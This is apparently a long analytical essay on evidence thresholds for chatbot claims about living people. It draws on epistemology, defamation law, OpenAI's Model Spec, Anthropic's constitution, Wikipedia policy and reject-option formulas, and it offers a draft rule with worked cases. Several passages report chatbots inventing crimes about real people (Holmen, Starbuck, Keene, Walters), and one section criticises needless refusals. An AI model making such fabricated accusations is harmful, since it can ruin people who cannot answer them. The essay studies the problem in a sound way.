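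In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu reads Rudner's drug example as an early argument for moral encroachment, but adds that meeting a higher standard of evidence does not remove all moral responsibility. If scientists take every reasonable precaution and the drug still kills people, they may have reasoned well, but a moral wrong remains. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model met its evidence threshold and still accused an innocent person would owe that person a correction.

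### Honest confidence and a moving threshold

The opposing view, *evidentialism*, holds that evidence alone determines what a person is justified in believing. Gardiner defends it in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* by arguing that moral encroachment has some odd consequences. Suppose a man's clothing and behaviour give you good reason to think he belongs to a drug gang. You then learn that all the gang's members are Asian. He is Asian too, and few people in the area are. This is further evidence, but it also makes your belief partly about race and so may raise the moral stakes. On some versions of moral encroachment, this extra evidence could leave you less justified in holding the belief it supports.

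Gardiner thinks the woman at the Cosmos Club simply went beyond her evidence. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, you can conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow.

Enoch and Spectre deny in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that a belief by itself can wrong anyone. They imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. The smell raises the partner's estimate of the chance of a relapse from 10% to 80%. This would hurt the drinker, even though the partner has not settled on a belief, and it is difficult to argue that the partner should have ignored the smell. Enoch and Spectre accept that morality governs what people do around their beliefs, such as looking for more evidence or listening to an explanation, and speaking is also something people do around their beliefs.

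A developer has a practical reason to side with the evidentialists about confidence. If training taught a model to report 50% confidence in grave accusations that were 80% likely to be true, its confidence would no longer match its accuracy. A high confidence threshold for making such accusations would then penalise them a second time. Anyone checking the model would also be unable to tell whether a low figure meant weak evidence or a reluctance to accuse.

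Simion (2016), in *Assertion*, shows how to separate a speaker's confidence from the threshold for speaking. The paper discusses philosopher Jessica Brown's example of a husband who learns that his friend has known for weeks that the husband's wife was having an affair. The friend says he wanted to be absolutely sure before saying anything because he knew what it would do to the marriage. Brown concludes that knowing something is not always enough to make it proper to assert. Simion argues that the friend's knowledge did meet the standard for assertion, but a separate moral or practical standard required more. Similarly, a city's speed limit stays at 50 km/h when a child in the car feels carsick, but the driver should still slow down.

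A model can treat its claims in the same way. If it is 90% confident about both a man's job title and his criminal conviction, it might state the job title but leave out the conviction. Evidentialists can accept this because the model's confidence depends only on evidence, and defenders of moral encroachment can accept it because the stakes affect what the model says. A developer can therefore adopt the rule without settling their dispute.

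Models can, to some extent, separate their confidence from the threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model's confidence closely predicted its error rate, and without instructions it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, its decisions depended on both the threshold and its confidence. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

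Several leading models did worse in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). When the penalty for wrong answers rose, they changed neither their stated confidence nor how often they abstained. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that frequent abstention was the best strategy. Wang and colleagues regard both results as failures, but for the graded rule only the unchanged abstention is a problem, since a model's confidence should stay the same when the penalty for errors rises. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to change how often models abstain by prompting them. Its prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score, states rewards for correct answers and for abstaining and a penalty for errors, and presents abstention as a duty not to mislead people with poorly supported claims.

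### When a true warning matters more

Simion also considers a driver who has reason to exceed the speed limit because a child urgently needs a hospital. The stakes can lower a standard as well as raise it, which is a difficulty for the graded rule. A parent might ask a chatbot about a man who has offered to babysit. If he has a conviction for child abuse, a warning could protect the child, and the worse his crime, the more valuable the warning. But the rule requires the most evidence for this kind of accusation. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* makes the related point that high moral stakes make beliefs based on some racial generalisations easier to justify.

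Rudner's argument supports the objection, since he had both errors in mind. When an accusation is more serious, making it falsely is worse, but staying silent can be worse too, so seriousness alone does not determine the threshold. The graded rule as stated covers only the damage to the person accused. It should also cover what the user or someone else could lose if the model withholds a true claim.

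This correction does not justify warning the parent on a hunch. If a well-calibrated model gave warnings when it was 60% confident, four in ten of the men it warned about would be innocent. The model can help without accusing the man, by explaining how to check references and which official records are open to the parent. These checks are the better test Douglas describes, and they can reduce both kinds of error. They work less well when time is short or the records are closed. In an emergency, though, the user has often seen direct signs of danger, such as threats or injuries, and the model can give safety advice based on those without asserting anything about the man's past.

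### Whether prominence counts the same thing twice

A well-calibrated model will already make fewer claims about obscure people, because it assigns those claims lower probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 97% probability to a senator having a fraud conviction and a 60% probability to a village baker having one. A single threshold of 90% would allow the first claim and block the second. Raising the threshold for the baker because the model has little information about him would count the lack of evidence twice.

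This objection defeats the most obvious argument for including prominence. A defender could answer that models may be overconfident about obscure people, and that good calibration overall can hide this. For example, a model might make 1,000 claims at 90% confidence, 900 about well-known people and 100 about obscure people. If 828 of the first group and 72 of the second are right, the model is right 90% of the time overall, but 28% of its claims about obscure people are false. This is a serious fault, but the remedy is to correct the model's confidence about those people. A higher threshold would be a stopgap until the developer had done so.

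A separate adjustment for prominence therefore needs reasons that still apply when the model is equally sure about both people. Suppose it is 95% confident in both the accusation against the senator and the one against the baker. The two are equally likely to be false, but the consequences of a false accusation differ.

Many people who read that a well-known senator is in prison for fraud would find it odd that they hadn't heard about it, or would remember seeing the senator on the news the week before. A stranger who reads the same claim about the baker knows nothing to check it against. A web search may find nothing, but that doesn't show the claim is false, because most people's lives leave little trace online.

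The senator's name is also attached to thousands of articles, speeches and votes, so one false answer is a small part of what anyone reads about the senator. The baker may have only a shop listing, so the chatbot's answer could be most of what an employer or landlord ever reads about him, and they may decide before meeting him.

These considerations concern how likely readers are to believe a falsehood and how long they will go on believing it. The graded rule's measure of harm leaves this out because it counts only the damage a claim would do *if* people believed it. A developer can therefore consider prominence as well as harm without counting the same thing twice. But if the developer estimated the total damage an answer was likely to do, including the chance that readers would believe it, the estimate would already include prominence, and adding it again would be a mistake.

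The threshold should depend on the expected damage from each answer, because the model applies it to one answer at a time. Far more people ask about senators than about bakers, so a false claim about a senator may do more damage in total, but that total isn't a reason to demand stronger evidence for claims about senators.

### Gertz's reasons applied to a chatbot

In *Gertz*, the US Supreme Court let states give private people more protection from defamation than public figures, because public figures have more access to the press and have chosen to enter public life. The Court had in mind publishers that distribute the same words to all their readers. A chatbot answers one user at a time, which weakens both reasons.

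A senator can read a false newspaper story and reply in public, reaching many of the people who saw it. If a chatbot makes the same accusation, the senator cannot know who received it, and the next user may get a different version. Starbuck and Keene, both fairly well known, say their complaints to Google did not stop the errors.

Public figures still have some advantage. When thousands of people ask about a senator, somebody will probably tell the senator's office about a strange answer. The senator can then publish a denial, which news sites will repeat and a chatbot may find when it searches the web. The baker may never hear of the accusation, and if he does, he has no obvious place to publish a denial that a chatbot would find. So access to the press still matters, though more because it creates a written record than because it lets someone answer particular readers.

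Someone's choice to enter public life is also a weaker reason to tolerate mistaken claims about them when a chatbot makes the claims. A politician who runs for office accepts scrutiny and some of the mistakes that come with it, such as a reporter misreading a bank record during an investigation. It is hard to see why this should extend to the guesses of a model that has investigated nothing.

The public's interest in what officials do is a better reason for a lower threshold. American libel law tolerates some errors about officials partly so that fear of lawsuits does not deter accurate reporting. If chatbots declined to answer too often, citizens would likewise learn less about the people who govern them. This argument applies to claims about a minister's votes, contracts and expenses, but it gives little reason to lower the threshold for claims about the minister's marriage or health.

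### Voters and the locally powerful

A false accusation of rape can ruin a famous person's life as thoroughly as anyone else's. When the accused is a candidate for office, it can also mislead voters shortly before an election. The graded rule can address the first concern by setting a high threshold for grave accusations against public figures and a still higher one for the same accusations against private people. The invented sexual assault claims that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI should fall below the threshold in any sensible version of the rule, even though he is a public figure.

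Voters are a harder problem because the rule is based only on harm to the person a claim is about. A developer could also require stronger evidence because false claims can harm the public, particularly near an election. But voters are also worse off if a model withholds a true report that a candidate took bribes, so an election is more a reason to look for better evidence, such as by running a fresh search of reliable sources, than to stay silent.

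People can also have considerable local power without being famous. The owner of a small town's only factory may control the livelihoods of half the town's families and be unknown elsewhere. A landlord with 300 flats may be equally obscure. The graded rule would protect both as if they were powerless, and people who depend on them might miss useful warnings.

The rule would suppress some useful claims about private people, but much of what it suppressed would be guesswork, because a model usually has little reliable information about them. Claims supported by court judgments or safety inspections could still meet a high threshold. Tenants asking about a landlord would lose evidence that seldom reaches an official record, such as a dozen consistent complaints about withheld deposits on a local forum. If the threshold is lower for public figures because the public has an interest in how they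 use their power, the same reason applies to the landlord's treatment of tenants, though not to his private life. A rule that took account of a person's role in the particular claim would handle the landlord's case better than one based on fame alone.

### One standard for everyone

A developer could avoid these difficulties by requiring the same strong evidence for every claim about every person, but the model would then withhold many harmless and probably correct details, such as the year a novelist was born. A better rule would set the threshold by how much harm a claim could do, regardless of how prominent the person is. A fraud accusation would then need the same evidence whether it concerned a senator or a baker.

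Under this version, nobody would have to decide who counts as a public figure, a question that courts argue over at length. An obscure person who shared a celebrity's name could not lose protection because the model confused the two. The rule would also be closer to the GDPR's accuracy duty, and many people would find it fairer. Gardiner objects to moral encroachment partly because it can demand different amounts of evidence for two very similar beliefs, depending on the social position of the people they are about. Gardiner is writing about belief, but the same objection could naturally be made to a chatbot that repeats an accusation against one person and withholds an equally well-supported one against another.

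However, requiring the same evidence for everyone doesn't protect everyone equally if a false accusation against the baker is more likely to be believed and harder to correct than one against an official. A uniform standard strict enough to protect the baker could also suppress much useful information about officials. Suppose a calibrated model can make 1,000 damaging claims about officials' public conduct, each at 95% confidence. A 98% threshold would block all of them, withholding about 950 true claims to prevent about 50 false ones. The numbers would be the same for 1,000 claims about private people, but the public usually has much more use for the true claims about officials.

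A uniform strict standard would suppress the claims that fall between the two thresholds, and a developer can measure how many there are. Officials' conduct is often well documented, so a model that searches reliable sources may be able to raise its confidence in most true claims about it above the stricter threshold. If so, varying the threshold by harm alone would suppress few true claims and be much easier to apply, which makes it the better starting point. If tests showed that the strict standard was suppressing many well-supported claims about how people use public power, a developer would have good reason to add prominence as a factor and relax the standard for those claims alone.

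## Writing the rule: which people and which claims

A developer that wants its models to follow the graded rule has to write it down, usually in a *model specification*, a published description of how its models should behave. The two best-known, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, cover privacy and honesty, but neither appears to specify how much evidence a damaging claim about a person needs. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that drafters have had little outside help. The most useful precedent is a policy that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote for themselves.

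### OpenAI's Model Spec

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should decline to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online, but it may give information about public figures that is generally available and unlikely to harm them. Where possible, it should support personal data with citations. In its examples, OpenAI also counts needless refusals as errors, such as refusing to give the phone number of a mayor's office or a list of estate agents.

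This rule covers the disclosure of true facts. The only evidence it requires is a citation, whether the fact is a phone number or a fraud conviction, and a model may state the fact without one if none is available.

In a list of risks elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands its task but carries it out badly. Another example is giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The suggested remedies, such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty, would apply to almost any mistake, and none becomes stricter as the possible damage grows.

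A year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that these people include anyone who appears in the model's work, as well as its users.

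KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes a rule of "contextual integrity" in the new version. Information that suits a private reply may not belong in an email, so if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it. This rule also concerns true information. A drafter could derive the graded rule from honesty about uncertainty and care for the people affected, but coverage of the rewrite describes no rule that combines them this way. Without one, a model could truthfully call an accusation unconfirmed and still pass it on.

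The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, so a drafter would have to choose one for the graded rule. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Users can switch off a user-level rule by asking, and even hints from the context can override a guideline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

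If the graded rule were a user-level default, anyone who wanted gossip could cancel it by asking for the model's best guess, and the person accused would have no say. So at least the part about grave accusations belongs at a level users cannot change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the description of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A ban on inventing crimes would fit with those rules. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so developers would still have to check whether models followed the ban.

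### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They want Claude to be honest, which includes expressing no more confidence than it has. They also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude acts on from third parties, whose interests it should still take into account. If someone asked Claude about Holmen, he would be a third party. They want Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, and how vulnerable the people affected are, when deciding whether to risk it.

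A model that weighed all this well might arrive at something like the graded rule by itself, but the constitution does not state it. The constitution leaves some matters, such as legal constraints, to more specific guidelines, which would be a natural place for instructions on defamation.

Askell and colleagues also say that a clear rule is better than judgment when errors are so harmful that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could otherwise gain by manipulating it. Grave accusations against private people meet all these conditions. One false accusation can get someone fired, a model can mistake recognising a name for knowing about the person, and a user with a grudge may try to get the model to make an accusation. A wrong job title raises much less concern on each count, so judgment is probably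 enough for claims of that kind.

Askell and colleagues warn, though, that a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a user discussed emotions, even when this didn't help the user, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. A blunt ban on discussing private people could have a similar effect. The rule should therefore include the reason for it, that a false accusation can ruin someone who has no good way to answer it. The rule should also treat needless refusals as failures, in line with their view that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

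### Wikipedia's policy on living people

In 2005 an anonymous editor changed the Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler to falsely suggest that he had been involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The suggestion stayed there for about four months. Wikipedia's editors wrote a policy on biographies of living persons later that year, and it now applies to every page on the site.

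Under the policy, editors must remove any contentious claim about a living person that lacks a good source, without waiting for a discussion. Anyone who wants to restore the claim has to justify it. The graded rule also keeps a claim about a person out until there is enough evidence for it.

The required evidence also depends on how well known the person is. An allegation against a public figure belongs in an article if it is noteworthy, relevant and documented by several reliable independent sources, even if the subject dislikes it. Editors should describe it as an allegation and include any denial. When writing about people who are not well known, editors should include only material relevant to whatever made the person notable, rely on high-quality secondary sources, and take special care with anything that could damage the person's reputation.

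The rules on crime are stricter. Editors must presume people innocent until a court convicts them, and an arrest or a charge is not a conviction. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime or is accused of one, unless there has been a conviction. This is a strong default, but "seriously consider" allows exceptions.

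The policy bars editors from using trial transcripts or other court records to support claims about living people, even though these records look like the best possible evidence of a conviction. One problem is that an editor who finds a record for a David Jones may wrongly conclude that it concerns the David Jones in the article. A newspaper that reports the trial has usually established who the defendant is. A language model that searches for a name faces the same problem as the editor, and Google's AI Overviews appear to have made this kind of mistake with James Keene. A chatbot can reasonably use court records, but it needs evidence that the record and the question are about the same person.

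Editors use a supplementary page of advice to decide who counts as *low-profile*. They mainly consider whether the person has sought attention. Someone who gives interviews as an expert, promotes their own work or holds a prominent position of authority is usually high-profile, while someone interviewed as a witness to a crash usually isn't. People who withdraw from public life can become low-profile again. Editors argue over individual cases on discussion pages, sometimes for a long time.

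This approach avoids the mistake of measuring prominence by the amount of coverage. A kidnapping victim may appear in 10,000 articles without having sought the attention, and counting search results would put them in the same category as a film star.

A developer can't copy all of Wikipedia's policy. Wikipedia's editors decide what belongs in an encyclopaedia, so they can leave out a well-sourced allegation that isn't important enough. But a chatbot's user has often asked a specific question and may have a good reason for asking, such as hiring a carer. Wikipedia's articles are also public, so any reader who spots an error can correct it for everyone.

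### Deciding whom to protect

A drafter could divide people into fixed categories, as Wikipedia does, or use a sliding scale. With a scale, the model would have to estimate where each person falls, and two auditors would struggle to agree on whether someone's prominence was four or five out of ten. Fixed categories are easier to check, but they treat people just on either side of a boundary very differently.

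It is easier to ask whether the claim concerns a *public role*. Such roles would include holding office, presenting work to the public, and running a business that other people depend on. A famous footballer's goals and an obscure landlord's treatment of tenants would then count as public, and the footballer's divorce as private. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a minister's illness, which is private until it stops the minister from doing the job.

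People who are briefly newsworthy because of an event are harder to classify as public or private. Wikipedia's editors generally avoid writing a biography of an otherwise low-profile person whom reliable sources cover only in connection with a single event, unless that person had a substantial, well-documented part in a significant event. John Hinckley Jr. has an article because he tried to assassinate Ronald Reagan, but a bystander would not get one. A model can similarly describe an event without naming bystanders. If the user asks about a bystander, it can repeat what reliable sources report about that person's part in the event, but it should treat the rest of their life as private. Extra care makes sense because such people may have the half-familiar names that lead models to guess.

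Children should count as private except for work they do in public, such as acting in a film. Having a famous parent should make no difference. The protection should also continue after they grow up, since a claim that a woman of 30 stole a car at 14 can still lose her a job.

English and American law generally do not allow libel suits on behalf of the dead, who can no longer be hurt by a claim. But a false story that a man killed himself after abusing his daughters would hurt the daughters. Wikipedia extends its policy on living people to those who died recently, for two years at most, with particular concern for material that affects living relatives. A drafter could drop the time limit and ask whether the claim would hurt an identifiable living person. If the model doesn't know whether someone has died, it should assume they are alive.

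The same question applies to small firms. An accusation against a supermarket chain doesn't single out any one person, but if a plumber trades under her own name, "the firm cheats its customers" means that she does. Wikipedia's policy does not normally protect companies, with the caveat that a harmful claim about a very small group may be impossible to separate from a claim about its members. Customers still need to know about bad plumbers, so the rule should allow a model to report documented complaints with their source.

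### Sorting claims by the damage they do

How much a claim hurts someone depends on what people would do if they believed it, so a list of sensitive subjects is only a starting point. Crime is the most obvious subject on it. Police can question, arrest or charge someone, a court can convict or acquit them, and an appeal can overturn the verdict. A model should not treat evidence of an arrest as evidence of a conviction. It should also look for the outcome, because an accurate report of a charge becomes misleading if a court later acquits the defendant.

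Claims about consensual sexual conduct can be just as damaging as accusations of crimes such as sexual assault. The harm depends on where the subject lives. A claim that someone is gay may cause little trouble in one country and lead to prison in another.

People can lose work over a claim that they have HIV, an addiction or a mental illness, even if the claim doesn't suggest they did anything wrong. Models can also infer such conditions, for instance by diagnosing a user's former husband with a personality disorder from a description of two arguments. The model can discuss the behaviour the user described, but it doesn't have enough evidence for a diagnosis. A privacy rule may bar claims about health or sexuality even when the evidence is excellent.

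The damage from a claim of professional dishonesty depends on the person's occupation. A claim that someone altered figures would embarrass most people but could end an accountant's career. Regulators in many professions publish registers and disciplinary rulings, so a model can often check these claims. Claims about bankruptcy and debt matter most to landlords and lenders. Insolvency registers can help, but a model must check the date and confirm that the entry refers to the right person.

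A claim that clears someone can usually rest on weaker evidence than an accusation, because a man will rarely suffer if a model wrongly states that a court acquitted him. But "she was cleared of fraud" also reveals that someone accused her of fraud, which is harmless if the user already knows but may be damaging otherwise. Clearing one person can also harm someone else. If a model wrongly says that a babysitter was cleared of child abuse, a parent may hire him, and saying that a complaint was invented implies that the person who made it lied.

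Even a refusal to answer can imply an accusation. If a model replies "I can't discuss his criminal record", the user may well conclude that he has one. When the model lacks evidence, it should use wording that would be equally appropriate for someone with no record, such as "I have no reliable information about that."

### Where the claim comes from

A claim may come from the model's memory, from a document or search result, or from the user, and each needs different treatment.

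A model's memory is the weakest source for a damaging claim. The model usually cannot tell where it learned something, whether the information is out of date, or whether it has combined two people with the same name. Memory may be good enough for a claim about a well-known politician's conviction if thousands of articles reported it. But the model should need an outside source for a damaging claim about a private person, however confident it is.

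When the model relies on a document or search result, it should check that the page contains the claim, that the claim is about the right person, and that whoever wrote it is reliable. The first check matters because Wolf River Electric and Keene both say that Google's AI cited pages that did not contain the accusations. If a user uploads a lawsuit and asks for a summary, the model needs to report the claimant's accusations accurately and make clear that they are allegations, but it does not need to establish whether they are true. ChatGPT failed to report accurately in Mark Walters's case, when it invented the contents of a complaint.

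Users often describe people they know, and the model usually can't check what they write. It can still help someone who says their brother owes them money without first establishing that he does. According to KIberblick, the new Model Spec requires models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and this distinction is useful here too. If a user says a man shouted at them, the model can repeat that as the user's account ("you told me he shouted at you"), but saying "he is abusive" adds a judgment to it.

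A user may also slip an accusation about a stranger into a question, such as "Why did the school sack Mr Evans for theft?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August 2026 version of the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Here the model should say it has found no evidence that the school sacked him, rather than suggest why the school might have done so. It should never offer one user's account to another as information. If a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbour deals drugs, the chatbot must not repeat this to the next person who asks about him.

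### A draft rule

A short version of the rule, addressed to the model, could read:

> A false accusation can ruin someone who has no good way to answer it. Needless silence also does harm, so answer as fully as the evidence allows.
>
> 1. Before making a claim about an identifiable living person, consider how much it would hurt them if people believed it. Do the same for claims about dead people and small firms that would hurt an identifiable living person.
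> 2. If the claim would do little damage, take ordinary care to be accurate.
> 3. If it would do serious damage, make it only if a reliable source contains it and is clearly about this person. Rely on memory only for widely reported facts about a public role.
> 4. State as fact that someone committed a crime or acted dishonestly only if a court or other official body has found this or the person has admitted it. Otherwise, report it only as an allegation, with a reliable source, the date and any known outcome. Unless it concerns a public role, mention it only if the user's question calls for it.
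> 5. Accept weaker evidence for a claim that clears someone, unless believing it could put others at risk. Don't use it to accuse someone else or to reveal an accusation the user hasn't raised.
> 6. Treat what users tell you about people they know as their account. Help them without confirming or adding to it.
> 7. If the evidence is too weak, leave out the claim without hinting at it. Answer the rest and say where the user can check.

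This version requires stronger evidence mainly when a claim could do more harm, and it relaxes the requirements slightly for public roles. A developer who wanted to start with harm alone could delete the references to public roles in points 3 and 4. The draft doesn't define "serious damage" or "reliable source", so examples would have to show what they mean. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

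### Six cases

A user asks how a US senator voted on a border bill. The model should look up the vote and answer, even though the question names a person, because the claim concerns a public role and the Senate publishes its votes. It should check which vote it has found, since a senator may vote to begin debate on a bill and later vote against the bill itself. If the user asks whether the senator "betrayed" border towns, the model can give the vote and the senator's stated reasons.

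**A councillor's expenses.** Hardly anyone outside the town has heard of its local councillor, but her expenses are paid with public money. English councils publish what they pay each councillor every year, and the model can give those figures with their source. It would need an official finding or an admission to say that she fiddled her expenses. If the only evidence is a local newspaper report that auditors queried £1,200 of travel claims, the model can mention the report, even in answer to a general question about her record, as long as it names the newspaper and makes clear that a query is not a finding. Wikipedia normally requires several sources for an allegation against a public figure, but many towns have only one newspaper, so that requirement would protect local officials from scrutiny.

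**A teacher named in one news story.** A newspaper reported two years ago that a school had suspended a teacher while it investigated missing money from a class trip. If a user asks who the teacher is, the model should leave out the suspension. If the user asks about the investigation, the model can summarise the report, give its date and search for the outcome. If it finds none, it should say so, because many investigations end without further coverage. The case is harder if a parent asks whether there is any reason not to let the teacher handle money for another trip. The suspension is relevant to that question, so the draft rule allows the model to mention the report if it clearly concerns the same teacher. The model should also suggest asking the school, which will know how the investigation ended.

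A user wants help writing a letter to a neighbour who, the user says, has been stealing parcels. The model should help without asking for proof, but it should keep the letter to what the user saw. "I saw you take a parcel from my porch on Tuesday" is better than "You are a thief". If the user only noticed that parcels had gone missing, the letter shouldn't claim that anyone saw the neighbour take them. A post in a neighbourhood group needs more caution because its readers haven't heard the neighbour's side. The model could offer to write a post that describes the thefts and asks for information without naming him.

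**A novel with an invented villain.** The rule doesn't apply to a poisoner who exists only in a novel, even if someone happens to share the character's name, because the story makes no claim about a real person. But if the user wants to give the villain the name, workplace and home town of a real dentist, readers may recognise the dentist and wonder whether the story is true. The model can suggest changing those details. A realistic news report of a former boss's arrest is a different case, even if the user calls it fiction, because it could easily circulate without that label.

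**Confirming that someone was cleared.** A user has heard that a nurse was accused of harming patients and asks whether she was cleared. The user already knows about the accusation, so confirming the outcome reveals nothing damaging. The model should search for the outcome and state it first. It should be specific, because an acquittal, a dropped charge and a conviction overturned on appeal are different outcomes. If it finds no report of the outcome, it should say so without implying that she is guilty. If the nurse is applying to care for the user's mother, the model should also suggest checking the professional register. Naming a colleague as the person really responsible would be a new accusation and would need as much evidence as any other.

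An overcautious model could do harm in this last case. If someone asks whether Arve Hjalmar Holmen killed his sons, a model that finds the coverage of his complaint should say that he did not and that ChatGPT made the story up. If it declined to discuss him because he is a private person, the user would still wonder whether the story was true.

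## Setting the evidence threshold and judging whether it is met

The draft rule specifies what kind of source a damaging claim needs, but not how confident a model should be that the source is right and that it concerns the person the user asked about. Engineers faced a similar problem decades before chatbots, when they built machines that had to decide whether to answer or leave a case to a human.

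### A formula for the threshold

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it, which usually means passing it to a person. Chow derived the rule that gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. In the version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes, the machine rejects an input when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, so the machine should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.8.

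For claims about people, let *b* be the value of stating a true claim, *c* the damage from stating a false one, and *w* the cost of withholding a true one. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, stating it has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Withholding it has an expected value of −*pw*, because silence costs something only if the claim was true. The model should therefore speak when

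pb − (1 − p)c > −pw

which rearranges to

p > c/(b + c + w)

Chow's rule gives the same answer in the example above. A correct reading is 0.2 better than a rejection, and a wrong one is 0.8 worse. Putting *b* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *w* = 0 into the formula gives 0.8.

The values in this table are invented, and their unit is arbitrary.

| Claim and reason for asking | b | w | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
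| A novelist's year of birth, for a quiz | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| A stranger's job title, out of curiosity | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| A stranger's fraud conviction, out of curiosity | 1 | 0 | 90 | 98.9% |
| The same conviction, before lending him money | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90% |
| A stranger's child abuse conviction, out of curiosity | 1 | 0 | 900 | 99.9% |
| The same conviction, before hiring him to babysit | 50 | 50 | 900 | 90% |

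The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b* + *w*. In this table, a false accusation of child abuse does ten times as much damage as a false accusation of fraud, but a true warning of abuse is also worth ten times as much to the parent as a true warning of fraud is to the lender, so the two thresholds are the same. If the person asking is merely curious, the value of a true answer stays small however serious the accusation, and the threshold rises with the harm, as the graded rule requires.

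A developer who counts the same benefit under both *b* and *w* will set the threshold too low. If a true warning saves the lender from a bad loan, that saving belongs in *b*. The term *w* covers any further harm from silence, for instance if the lender takes "I found nothing" to mean that the man has a clean record.

### Harm, prominence and the user's reasons

Harm and prominence both affect *c*. Suppose a false fraud accusation would do 100 units of damage if readers believed it. If 90% of readers would believe it about a village baker and 30% about a senator, *c* is 90 for the baker and 30 for the senator. If *b* + *w* is 10 for both, the thresholds are 90% and 75%. A developer who starts with harm alone would assume that readers are equally likely to believe the accusation about anyone.

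The user's reason for asking affects *b* and *w*, but the model usually can't verify it. Someone who wants gossip about a neighbour can claim to be hiring him as a babysitter. A developer could therefore set a minimum evidence threshold for grave accusations that applies whatever reason the user gives.

The harm of silence also depends on what else the model can offer. If it can direct the parent to an official check that takes a day, the benefit of stating the accusation immediately and the harm of withholding it are both small. If *b* + *w* falls from 100 to 20, the parent's threshold rises from 90% to about 98%. In an emergency, the check might come too late, so the threshold would stay lower.

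Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities and costs are usually unavailable even for much simpler decisions. But a developer can take a proposed threshold and calculate the tradeoff it implies. A 95% threshold implies that the harm of a false claim is 19 times the benefit of stating a true one instead of withholding it, and a 99% threshold implies that it is 99 times the benefit. People can argue about which ratio is closer for an invented criminal conviction, even if they can't put a number on the harm itself. The model doesn't need an exact probability either, because it only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

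A larger problem is that the probabilities may be consistently too high or too low. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes using different thresholds for different classes of case. A higher threshold for private people, used as a stopgap while a model is overconfident about them, would be one example.

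### The same threshold as a test score

Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule is a special case of the formula. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, then award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *b* = 1, *w* = 0 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*.

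A 90% threshold therefore corresponds to a penalty of 9 points, and a 99% threshold to a penalty of 99. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

A developer could use this to score a wrong birthday at −1 and an invented conviction at −99. Kalai and colleagues want the test to state each threshold openly, because a single model can then score best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better will depend on the penalty. The graded rule is harder to apply to ordinary users' questions, because they don't come with a threshold. The model has to estimate the harm of a claim before it knows how confident it needs to be, and training has to teach it to make that estimate and apply the resulting threshold.

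### A dentist with three namesakes

Suppose a user asks whether their dentist, Helen Price, has ever been disciplined. The model searches and finds a regulator's notice suspending a dentist called Helen Price, but the regulator's register lists four dentists with that name. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that the notice concerns the user's dentist is 25%.

The user has mentioned that the dentist works in Leeds, and the notice also gives Leeds. We can assume that the town is certain to match if the notice is about the user's dentist. If it is about one of the others, the chance of a match is one in twenty. A match is therefore 20 times as likely if the notice is about the user's dentist, so the odds become 20 to 3, which is a probability of 20/23, or about 87%.

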